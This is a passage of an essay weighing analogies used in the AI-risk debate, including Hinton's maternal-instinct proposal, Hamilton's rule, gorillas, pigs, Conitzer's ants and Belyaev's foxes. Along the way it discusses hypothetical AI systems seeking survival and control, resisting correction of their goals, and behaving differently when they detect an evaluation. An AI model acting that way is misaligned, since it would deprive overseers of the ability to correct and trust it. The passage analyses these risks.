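Advocates of an analogy emphasize the similarities, and critics emphasize the differences. Bartha says that the presentation of such an argument is "always partisan", which applies equally to arguments made by people who expect disaster. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that writers on AI risk pick comparisons for the picture they evoke. He lists ten examples from public statements, including comparisons of AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and an unseen actress playing a part.

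Barnett's main example comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear your face off when it is grown, however charming it is and however well you raise it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee illustrates well that an AI could logically turn out to have the wrong goals, but he sees no reason to prefer it as a guide to how likely this is. He makes a similar complaint about comparing AI training to human evolution, since one could instead compare it to the learning a person does within a lifetime.

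Barnett is right about this, because searching for a convenient example is a good way to prove that something can happen but a very bad way to find out how often it does. A mathematician who wants to show that a certain kind of number exists may look wherever she likes, but the example she finds won't tell her how common such numbers are. Similarly, a pessimist can reasonably cite the chimpanzee as a warning, but not as a forecast. Barnett complains that audiences constantly treat it as a forecast, often with the speaker's encouragement.

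He says people use analogies to explain a new concept, to put a picture in somebody's head, or to supply an example from a reference class (a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule and used to obtain a starting probability). He thinks the first two uses are generally bad as arguments, and the third is weak until someone has searched for all the relevant examples, including those that count against the preferred view.

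One critic answered that golden retrievers are the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that people don't generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. He still said that there was no strong argument for either animal. Both sides were now discussing how the animals came to behave as they do, which is the vertical relation in Hesse's table. This was more useful than discussing whether an AI is "like" a chimpanzee.

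Several people defended analogies because their assumptions are easy to see. David Manheim pointed out that the AIs in question do not exist yet, so Barnett could not describe them from observation either. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but Manheim thought this was informal reasoning with unstated comparisons. With an analogy, he said, at least it's clear what the argument is. Another critic noticed that Barnett's description of AIs "born directly into our society" and socially integrated with people was likely to make readers think of children. An explicit comparison with children would have been easier to challenge. Barnett replied that he had made the description evocative on purpose but had not meant it as an argument, and he added a paragraph to the post to say so.

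The defence works for explicit comparisons, but it covers less than its supporters suggest. A speaker who draws an analogy says that two things are alike, but doesn't say which other features of the source listeners may also carry over. One commenter preferred aliens to today's language models as a comparison, because the word "alien" conveys that we have no idea what to expect and so doesn't encourage a detailed false picture, but it made Barnett think of a Hollywood species bent on extermination. An analogy also leaves out how many other comparisons the speaker considered and dropped, and in the worked example that number made the difference between 67 and 50.2 per cent.

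Chris Leong suggested presenting analogies in pairs as a partial remedy. A writer would give their preferred analogy and a plausible alternative, then explain why theirs is better or where between the two they think AI lies. Leong thought the conversation with Cotra did fairly well by this standard because it also considered the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett thought this view poorly represented what well-informed optimists believe. As his objection shows, a writer who chooses both analogies can still pick a weak alternative.

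Another participant argued that people should be free to use analogies but should treat them as low-grade evidence, weaker than reference classes or models (explicit accounts of how a system works). The participant thought it fair to answer one analogy with another, as long as the discussion soon moves on to which one resembles AI in the relevant ways. On this view, analogies and reference classes differ only in degree. A proposed reference class is still an analogy if an opponent can easily reply with an equally natural class that supports the opposite conclusion.

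This ranking seems about right, but people can also choose a reference class to suit their conclusion, so the rule for choosing cases has to be set before anyone looks at how they ended. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* accepts that anyone who uses analogies to establish how often something happens must cover the whole class. Yet its author also promises to scrutinise analogies meant to express scepticism about AI risk, having found many of them low in quality and made in bad faith. That may be a sensible policy for teaching examples, but a collection filtered this way couldn't be used to estimate how often the stronger party treats the weaker one well.

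## A mother and her baby

The best-known favourable case in the current debate comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has warned since 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Egan reported his reasoning for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton thinks technology companies will fail to keep people dominant and AI submissive, because systems much smarter than us will find ways around any restriction and could manage us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He said a baby controlling its mother was the only model we have of a less intelligent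 thing controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore thinks developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it still cares about people once it is smarter than they are.

Hinton is proposing a design goal, not claiming that superior minds look after inferior ones. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton thus accepts instrumental convergence, the second premise of the pessimistic argument. He wants to build in maternal instincts as a counterweight, which would be unnecessary if he believed that intelligence brought care by itself. He told the conference that he didn't know how to do this technically.

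Hinton has kept working on the idea. In December 2025 he told an interviewer that he had held it for only a few months (Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, 2025). He also said that an AI's care should be unconditional, as he takes a mother's to be, and that only other AI mothers could restrain one that went rogue. In February 2026, the description of a Canadian radio programme gave his aim as an AI that cares more for us than for itself (Mofibo, *Why AI needs to be nicer to us and develop 'maternal instincts'*, 2026). That month he also told a Canadian Senate committee that research was urgently needed on how to stop AI systems from "wanting to take control" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). By the spring he was telling a Toronto audience that the AI should want people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential".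 BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he addressed the obvious worry that a superintelligent AI could edit the maternal instinct out of its own code. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports his answer. A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is the same reasoning as in the story of Gandhi and the pill, and it seems sound, but it applies to any final goal. An AI with a slightly wrong version of maternal care would have just as much reason to protect that version, so the developers would need to get it right before the AI could resist correction.

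### Where a mother's care comes from

Hinton credits evolution with making mothers care, and biologists have a fairly precise account of how it did so. It starts from a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours a costly act of help when

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the one who receives the help and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring gained or lost. The term r is relatedness, roughly the chance that the two share a particular gene because they both inherited it from a recent common source. For a mother and her child, r is 0.5.

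Suppose that a certain kind of care brings a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1. For a mother and her own child,

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 > 1

so selection favours the tendency to give this care. For an adult and an unrelated infant,

0 × 3 = 0 < 1

and selection works against it. Raising the benefit to 300 would make no difference, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. Help for a stranger can still evolve if the helper gets something back, but then the help has no net cost and c is no longer positive.

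Intelligence is not one of the terms. A cleverer mother may find better ways to help, which would raise b, but cleverness alone gives her no reason to want to help. A superintelligent AI would share no genes with anybody, so whatever made it care about people would have to come from somewhere else.

Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies spread over many generations, not what a mother has in mind. She wants her baby to be well for the baby's own sake, which makes its welfare one of her final goals. Adoptive parents can want the same thing just as much, even with a relatedness of zero. This is possible because people evolved to respond to cues, such as a newborn's smell or cry, rather than to relatedness itself. In ancestral conditions, those cues usually came from a relative.

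Hormones do much to prepare a mother to care for her young. Around the time of birth, changes in oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin act on brain circuits that make the young attractive to her. Mother rats are drawn to pups in general and carry stray ones back to the nest, whereas a ewe bonds with a particular lamb and does not retrieve it. Yet Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* reports that damage to certain core brain regions makes mothers of both species lose interest in their young.

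An animal can also behave like a parent without giving birth. In mouse experiments that National Geographic (2018) describes, virgin females learned to retrieve pups within 12 hours, and males learned in three to five days. The neuroscientist Daphna Joel warns in the same article against drawing conclusions about human brains from mouse brains. Still, the result gives some support to Marie Boran, a technology columnist who complains that Hinton's metaphor treats care as naturally feminine. In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) adds that the notion of a maternal instinct is itself contested, because it doesn't fit how varied pregnancy and caregiving are. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" without losing much, since he only needs an example of a stronger party that reliably cares for a weaker one, and fathers or adoptive parents would do as well.

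Cues can also go wrong. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the warblers exhaust themselves feeding a chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest. The chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The chick is also a less capable creature steering a more capable one, so Hinton's "only model" is not quite the only one. An AI mother's care would need some cue to attach to, and a cue that picked out human welfare well during training might pick out something else later.

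### When parents withhold care

Hinton's claim that a mother's care is unconditional is the weakest part of the analogy. Most mothers go to extraordinary lengths for their children, but parents in a great many societies have killed or abandoned newborns, usually in recognisable circumstances.

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reviewed anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for their book *Homicide* (1988). For 35 of them, the accounts gave circumstances in which people killed infants. In 21 of the 35, these included the baby being deformed or very ill. Other circumstances were the birth of twins, a birth too soon after an older sibling's, the lack of a man to help support the child, and a father who was not the mother's husband. Such accounts show when people killed infants, but not how many they killed.

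Most of these circumstances correspond to a term in Hamilton's rule. A baby that is unlikely to survive gains less from care. If b falls from 3 to 1.5 while c stays at 1, then r × b is 0.75 and selection no longer favours the care. A second twin, or a baby born while its sister is still nursing, raises the cost. If b is 3 but c is 2, then r × b is 1.5, which is again less than c. When the father is another man, the husband's relatedness to the baby is zero, although the mother's is still 0.5. People in these societies weren't calculating these terms, and poverty, shame and custom must have mattered a great deal. But the fit is close enough to suggest that the care always depended on its costs.

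Other mammals make similar choices. Giant pandas often bear twins, and a mother in the wild usually raises one and leaves the other to die. Infants are in greater danger when the adult in charge is unrelated to them. When new male lions take over a pride, they commonly kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard, in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies* (2014), found that males had killed infants of their own species in 119 of the 260 mammal species they examined.

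The lions come close to a controlled comparison. The lioness and the new male have about the same advantage over a cub in intelligence, but she feeds it and he kills it. They differ in relatedness, hormones and what each stands to gain, so the gap in intelligence cannot explain the lioness's good treatment of the cub. The analogy of the mother and baby fails Bartha's test of prior association as evidence that superior intelligence leads to kindness, but passes it quite well as evidence that a strong attachment does, which is how Hinton uses it.

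He could reply that engineers needn't copy the conditions along with the care, so they needn't build an AI that abandons people who are ill or expensive to keep. That is fair, but an AI with truly unconditional care would be a new kind of thing, and the record of actual mothers would be little evidence of whether anyone can build it.

The baby also may not *control* its mother. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that the two have partly different interests. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her caring for one of them only until the cost to the others exceeds the benefit to that child. A baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so selection favours its demanding care until the cost to its siblings is twice its own benefit. Between those two points, the baby cries for more and the mother tends to refuse, as at weaning. Its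 crying does influence her, but she decides what it eats and where it lives, and it cannot overrule her.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, objected to this part of the analogy at the same conference. Egan reports that she thinks the mother is the wrong framing and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim head, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in AI. Hinton has accepted that technology company leaders will dislike being the babies. He would presumably answer Li that dignity is no use if people are extinct. She could reply that a future in which adults have the standing of infants is a poor goal while other futures may be possible. Facts about mothers won't settle this disagreement, because it is about which outcomes are worth having.

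### Installing care in a machine

The philosopher Paul Thagard has objected that a computer couldn't have maternal care because, in Boran's summary, human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and Boran adds that a simulation doesn't guarantee what the machine will do when its incentives change. A *Psychology Today* post excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that the proposal is implausible but argues that critics must explain why the problem goes beyond what emotions are made of. It describes an attentive AI as easier to conceive of than a maternal one.

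They are right to ask for more, because the chemistry alone doesn't decide the matter. Oxytocin is part of how evolution got mammals to look after their young. An AI without it won't come to care by that route, but it might acquire the goal by another. Armstrong's argument about reward signals applies here: if developers can measure how well people are doing, they can train a system to raise that measure. Hinton told an interviewer in June 2026 that intelligence "isn't just biological", according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He was talking about consciousness, and care may be different. But his proposal requires only that the AI have human welfare as a final goal and act on it skilfully, even when nobody can make it do so, whether or not it feels anything.

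Thagard's objection has more force as a worry about reliability. A tired parent gets up in the night partly because the crying is unbearable, whether or not anyone is checking. A trained system may have learned only to score well on a measure of welfare, in which case it has no reason to keep helping people when helping no longer improves its score. An AI that had learned only to look motherly would still pass a test of its behaviour. Hinton himself raised the problem of testing such systems in Tenerife. According to Magdaleno, he called it the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, because an AI might notice an evaluation and behave differently in order to pass.

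A mother's care for her baby shows that a more intelligent party can hold a weaker one's welfare as a final goal, firmly enough to give up sleep for years. The orthogonality thesis predicts that this is possible, but the example doesn't show how to give an AI that goal. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for making a future superintelligence consistently put human safety first, and Hinton has not claimed to have one.

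## Humans and other animals

A mother's attachment to her baby is exceptional, and people feel no such attachment to most of the creatures in their power. Pessimists therefore often compare our future under AI to the lives of other animals under human control. Some optimists make the same comparison but choose different animals.

### Gorillas and sparrows

Several million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) called this "the gorilla problem" and imagined gorillas meeting to discuss whether producing a cleverer species had been a good idea, and deciding that it had been a terrible one. Bostrom makes the same comparison near the start of *Superintelligence*, observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

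Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that once we build systems with superhuman intelligence, we will have to keep power forever over things far more powerful than ourselves. By "power" he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

One objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can simply be "smarter than humans". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but this doesn't protect them, since they survive "only because we deign to allow it". In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he said they can easily remember 20-digit numbers, which exaggerates the research. In the best-known experiment, from 2007,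 a young chimpanzee beat students at recalling where up to nine numerals had flashed on a screen, and people who practised the task later matched him. Russell's argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because humans could still make chimpanzees extinct and chimpanzees couldn't do the same to humans.

The gorilla comparison concerns power, the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument. It gives a good reason to think that a much more capable party can end up deciding what happens to a less capable one, but it doesn't show what that party will decide. Humans both hunt gorillas illegally and work to save them, as the physicist Gleiser (2014) pointed out when discussing Bostrom's book. Bostrom also recognises that gorillas had no say in what humans would want, whereas humans act first with AI and may be able to influence what it wants.

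Bostrom's fable of the sparrows is about that first move. Some sparrows, tired of building nests and worried about the neighbourhood cat, decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests first working out how to tame an owl. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough, so they go looking for one and leave the taming for later. Gleiser notes that it is also hard to see how sparrows could learn to tame owls without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates his book to Scronkfinkle.

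The fable illustrates the danger of building something powerful before knowing how to control it, but much of its menace comes from the choice of an owl. Owls are dangerous to sparrows because they eat small birds, and they aren't especially clever. A crow would represent intelligence better but seem less threatening. Applying the fable to AI requires a reason to expect that an AI would want something at our expense, and instrumental convergence is meant to provide one. Something like the sparrows' plan does work in the Arctic, where geese nest close to snowy owls, which drive foxes away. The geese benefit without taming the owls, because the owls are defending their own nests.

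### The argument from pig farming

A short pessimistic argument from 2026 draws an analogy with how humans treat pigs. In 1379, a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for trampling a child, executed three and pardoned the rest. In 2025, according to the argument, humans gassed 1.48 billion pigs for meat. The argument is that human intelligence has not made people considerate towards pigs, so we shouldn't expect superhuman intelligence to make an AI considerate towards us.

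The figure of 1.48 billion pigs is about right. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that roughly 1.5 billion are slaughtered worldwide each year. China's statistics bureau reported 703 million for 2024, and the United States slaughtered about 130 million that year, so the two countries account for more than half. Worldwide counts take a year or more to appear, so the 1.48 billion is probably for a year before 2025. The claim about gas is not true worldwide. Slaughterhouses in England and Wales used carbon dioxide on nearly nine pigs in ten in 2022, but many elsewhere stun pigs with electricity, and people who slaughter a pig at home may not stun it at all. Where slaughterhouses do use gas, it normally makes the pigs unconscious and they die from bleeding, but the gas still causes them considerable distress.

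The medieval pardon was less merciful than it sounds. According to E. P. Evans's 1906 collection of animal trials, the Duke of Burgundy granted it at the request of a local prior. The prior owned some of the condemned pigs and didn't want to lose them, and he presumably ate them later.

Pig farming shows that intelligent agents can give another creature's welfare very little weight, which supports the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis. It is weaker evidence of how an AI would treat humans, because people kill pigs for food and an AI would not need to eat.

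### Three ways to live with a stronger party

One optimist has used biology and game theory to answer the sparrow fable at length. The optimist accepts that an AI may be powerful and have goals that conflict with ours, but makes two claims about the outcome. The first is that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three arrangements, none of them catastrophic.

Mutualism is a relationship that benefits both sides. Bacteria in our gut help us digest food, and we give them somewhere to live. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because they catch rodents more easily near the herd. The example with the largest gap in power is humans and bees. If some bees in 10,000 BC had worried that humans would one day be able to wipe them out, they would have been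 right, but they would have overlooked pollination, which gives humans a reason to protect bees.

Avoidance is common where fighting would do the participants more harm than good. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, and nobody has organised a campaign to eradicate them. Rival gangs and companies often divide up a market or look for a new one, since even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage when cornered. The optimist counts a relationship as avoidance even if it involves regular killing, as ours with mosquitoes does, as long as the killing doesn't escalate to wiping out the whole group.

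The optimist thinks humans are most often indifferent to other animals. We ignore most plankton, and an AI absorbed in mastering Go or making its own kind of art might ignore us.

The second claim is that nothing suggests relations between humans and AI would be different. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us. We should therefore expect the same mixture of outcomes as in nature, where catastrophes are rare.

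The comparison with other species is a serious attempt to use a whole class of cases, but how rare catastrophes look depends on which species are counted. Most pairs of species never compete for anything, so including every species of plankton will lower the rate of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans have dealings with 1,000 species, compete for land with 40 of them and wipe out 10 of those 40. The rate is 1 per cent among all the species and 25 per cent among the competitors. The second rate is the relevant one for an AI that wants resources we are using. It is also easy to forget extinct species, such as the moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand that disappeared within about two centuries of the first people arriving.

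The optimist's examples of mutualism are also less reassuring than they seem. Observers once saw a wolf seize a young gelada. The other monkeys attacked the wolf until it dropped the infant, then drove it off. The monkeys' ability to fight back must help to keep the peace. Bees can't do much to humans, but our need for them protects them. Even so, American beekeepers lost more than half of their colonies in the year to April 2025 and replaced them by splitting the survivors. This sustains the supply of almonds, but it's less clear that it is good for individual bees.

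Usefulness can also end. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities depended on them, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. The optimist suggests that an AI might hire people to hunt for rare orchids, or to train the robots that would do such jobs. Training the robots seems unlikely to keep people useful for long, since the robots would then do the jobs instead.

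### Why a larger gap in power matters

The claim that ability makes every option cheaper is true, but it doesn't follow that the mixture of outcomes stays the same. Let R be what the stronger party would gain from the land or energy that the weaker one uses, and M the value of the weaker party's services. Let K be the cost of removing the weaker party and A the cost of working around it. For a stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one's welfare, removal pays better than coexistence when

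R − K > M − A

Suppose that R is 10, M is 0, K is 100 and A is 20. Removal yields −90 and coexistence yields −20, so the stronger party leaves the weaker one alone. If better technology then divides both K and A by 20, K becomes 5 and A becomes 1. Removal now yields 5 and coexistence yields −1, so the stronger party removes the weaker one, even though K and A fell in the same proportion, as the optimist expected. As the gap in power grows, K and A both shrink towards zero, and the decision comes to depend on whether R or M is larger.

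Whaling followed this course. Blue whales were too fast for men in rowing boats, who mostly left them alone. Steamships and explosive harpoons then made them easy to catch, and during the twentieth century whalers killed nearly three million whales of all kinds. Better ships would also have made it easier to avoid whales, but whalers had no financial incentive to do so.

The optimist could reply that greater ability changes R and M too. An AI that can collect energy in space may have little use for our power stations. It could also bargain with us. Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them, and that we would gladly pay them to do some jobs in small spaces. These points are fair and might hold for a long time, but they make our safety depend on what an AI wants and what it can get elsewhere, which is roughly the pessimist's claim.

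Indifference is safe only when R is small. We leave plankton alone because we rarely want the space they occupy. Borneo, however, lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Hunters killed many of them, but loggers and plantation companies destroyed much of the forest without any hostility toward orangutans. The optimist concedes that an indifferent AI could do us great harm by accident. If it wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment, for example, the process would kill us. It is therefore odd for the optimist to count indifference among the arrangements that are not catastrophic. If instrumental convergence holds, we can't assume that R would be small.

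### Dogs, pigs and gorillas

Humans keep dogs as companions, raise pigs to eat, and have both hunted and rescued gorillas. Human intelligence is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the differences in treatment. Differences in the animals' own intelligence don't explain them either, since pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning, and gorillas are probably cleverer than both.

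Usefulness explains part of the difference between how people treat dogs and pigs, but it can either protect an animal or get it killed. People bred dogs to work and live alongside them, so a dog is usually most useful alive. A pig is useful mainly as meat, and on a modern farm it lives for about six months, although it could live for 15 years or more. Pigs are domesticated too, so their treatment is awkward for the optimist, who suggests that an AI might domesticate us and cites Bengal cats as animals that have benefited from domestication.

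Competition for land matters more for gorillas, because farmers and miners want the forests where gorillas live. Information Matters, an online magazine, notes that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s. Conservation has since brought them back to around 1,000. Rwanda now charges foreign visitors 1,500 dollars for an hour with a gorilla family, so gorilla habitat competes quite well with farmland as a source of income. The primatologist Martha Robbins and her colleagues compared groups of gorillas in the Virunga mountains over four decades. Groups with daily guards and veterinary care grew by about 4 per cent a year, while those without it shrank slightly. Other kinds of gorilla, which live in larger forests with fewer tourists, are still declining.

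Sentiment also affects how people treat animals, and it varies between people. South Korea passed a law in 2024 to end the dog meat trade from 2027, after many Koreans had come to think of dogs as pets, though dogs were no more intelligent than before. In the United States, where people spend enormous sums on dogs, shelters still put down roughly 334,000 of them in 2024.

Whether humans treat other animals well overall depends on what one counts. The figures below come from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (extinct and threatened species), WWF (population trends), the FAO (farming), American vets (pets) and field censuses (gorillas).

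| What is counted | Figure | Verdict on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species lost since 1500 | Fewer than 2 in 100 | Fairly good |
| Assessed species at risk of extinction | 28 per cent (October 2025) | Poor |
| Monitored populations of wild vertebrates | 73 per cent average fall, 1970–2020 | Very poor |
| Land animals killed for food | More than 80 billion a year | Terrible, unless their lives were good |
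| Pet dogs in the United States | About 90 million (2024) | Good |
| Mountain gorillas in the Virungas | About 250 in 1981, 604 in 2016 | Good, from a bad start |

The 73 per cent is an average of the changes in many separate populations, so it doesn't mean that 73 per cent of wild animals have gone. The species at risk are also not a random sample, because biologists have studied some groups much more than others. These details don't alter the main pattern. One can say that humans have let nearly all mammal species survive, but a count of individual animals has to give most weight to farms, where more than 25 billion chickens and about a billion pigs are alive at any time. The world has perhaps 700 million dogs, most of them stray or free-roaming.

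Species survival is also a very low standard for judging how humans would fare under an AI. If an AI kept a thousand people in two well-guarded parks and their numbers were rising, the human species would be doing as well as the mountain gorilla by that measure, but nearly everyone would call the situation a catastrophe.

### Has concern grown with knowledge?

An optimist may answer that the trend in people's concern for animals matters more than the total harm people do to them. People used to bait bears for fun, but now many people worry about the welfare of even lobsters. If this concern has grown as people learned more about animals, a mind that knew far more than we do might be kinder than we are.

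Some of the history fits. In 2021, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government and concluded that octopuses and crabs can probably feel pain. Parliament then included these animals in a law that requires ministers to consider the welfare of sentient creatures. Recordings of humpback whale song sold widely in the 1970s, and in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have since recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000. Cheaper products had already replaced most whale oil, which must have helped.

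The history of farming suggests the opposite. The number of pigs slaughtered each year has roughly quadrupled since 1961, while the number of people has grown by a factor of about 2.6. Scientists learned a great deal about pigs in that time, and some of what they learned made pigs' lives worse. Vitamin supplements and antibiotics, for example, allowed farmers to keep large numbers of animals crowded indoors all their lives. Knowledge about an animal is as useful for exploiting it as for helping it. Conversely, Jains in India were avoiding harm to insects more than two thousand years ago, long before neuroscience existed.

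People can also adjust what they believe to suit what they eat. The psychologist Brock Bastian and his colleagues asked meat-eaters to rate the mental abilities of cows and sheep. The participants rated an animal lower when they had read that it would be killed for food than when they had read that it would move to another field.

Knowledge can probably extend people's concern for animals when they already have some and can act on it without giving up much. Learning that an octopus feels pain matters to someone who dislikes causing pain. An AI that gave pain no weight could learn the same fact and use it only to predict what octopuses will do. Growing human concern for animals is therefore some reason for hope about an AI with roughly human sympathies, but it doesn't show that knowledge would produce those sympathies.

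### What the ants could ask for

All of this assumes that the weaker party would recognise good treatment. A vet may have to shoot an injured gorilla with an anaesthetic dart before treating it, and the other gorillas react as if to an attack. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes this difficulty much further in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, and asks what the ants should have requested. In his scenario, the humans must do what the ants want, according to the ants' own concepts rather than human ideas of good treatment, because people usually hope to keep that kind of control over AI.

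He answers with seven short imaginary memoirs by the humans. In the first, they devotedly build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so nobody knows what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In the second, they have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm and could not acquire one.

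Tighter rules prevent such surprises but also keep the humans from helping. In one memoir, the humans can study a deadly fungus but can't act on what they learn. In another, they can only pass on information, which the ants can't understand. In a third, they can take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

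In one of the last two memoirs, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans colonise the galaxy to protect ants that must stay on Earth exactly as they are. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would want to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

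Conitzer assumes that the humans sincerely follow the instructions, so his problem would remain even if someone found a way to give an AI the intended goal. How serious it is depends on how much people resemble ants. Animal welfare researchers learn something about what hens and pigs want by measuring how hard they will work for food, space or company, and people can express much more than hens can. We can also ask for general things, such as being consulted or being able to reverse a decision. Conitzer allows that AI might surpass us by less than we surpass ants, in which case we could still understand its proposals with enough time and help. He finds no good reason to be confident of this, and offers quantum physics as a sign that we may already be near the limits of what we can understand. If he is right, an AI could sincerely ask us what we wanted, and our best answer might still leave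 out most of what it could do for us.

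## Bred dogs and evolved humans

Dogs come from wolves that people lived with and bred over thousands of years, and an optimist can cite them as a case in which selection produced minds that suit people very well. Pessimists cite another case of selection, the evolution of human minds. Both are analogies for training an AI, which is also a kind of selection because it scores a system's responses and adjusts the system to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

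### Two kinds of selection

For millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever traits left more copies of an organism's genes in later generations. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Selection for it shaped the whole human mind, yet hardly anyone cares about it. People want sex, food, friends and often children. These desires tended to spread genes in ancestral conditions, but people went on wanting sex after they had invented contraception, and few men are eager to donate sperm, even though it could give them many more genetic children.

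Yudkowsky used this example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and stressed how late human aims separated from fitness. The separation came with contraception rather than farming, during a burst of technological change that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. The worry is that an AI trained to score well might develop a goal that merely correlated with high scores, and that nobody would notice until it was capable enough to achieve that goal in another way.

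The optimistic analogy replaces natural selection with a breeder. Breeders favoured dogs that were friendly to people, and most dogs now seek human company for its own sake.

| | Evolved humans | Bred dogs | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Natural selection, which has no foresight | Breeders, who can see what they are getting | Developers, using an automatic procedure |
| Selected for | Copies of genes in later generations | Friendliness, and skills such as herding | High scores for behaviour |
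| Resulting goals | Sex, status, children and much else | Human company and approval, in most dogs | In dispute |

The early history of dogs is poor evidence of what a deliberate breeder can do, because nobody recorded it. Domestication may have begun by accident, if the boldest wolves fed on scraps around human camps. Later breeders selected some dogs for fighting and succeeded, so breeding serves whatever aim the breeder has. A Soviet experiment on foxes is much better documented.

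### The farm foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began testing whether selecting foxes for tameness alone would make them behave like dogs. He started with 30 males and 100 females from an Estonian fur farm. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and took over after he died in 1985, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes matured at seven or eight months, the team graded them and bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The foxes had no training and little human contact, so differences in tameness would mainly reflect their genes.

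By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the team added a new top grade for them. These "elite" foxes whimpered for attention and licked people, as dogs do. They made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999, after at least 30 generations.

The team also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression, and these snarl at anyone who approaches. One species acquired opposite attitudes to people, depending on what the breeders selected for. This fits the orthogonality thesis, at least for foxes. But skill and attitude were not wholly separate. In 2005 the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues reported that pups from the tame line could follow a person's pointing finger about as well as dog puppies, and better than ordinary farm foxes, although nobody had selected them for this skill.

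Later research suggests that the experiment did not begin with truly wild animals. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and her colleagues traced the founding foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show people handling some of these foxes, and some had the kind of white patches that popular accounts credit to Belyaev. Lord and her colleagues were mainly criticising the idea that tameness brings floppy ears and patchy coats with it. The rise in tameness under Belyaev and Trut is still impressive, but earlier breeding had given them a head start of many generations.

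### Is training anything like evolution?

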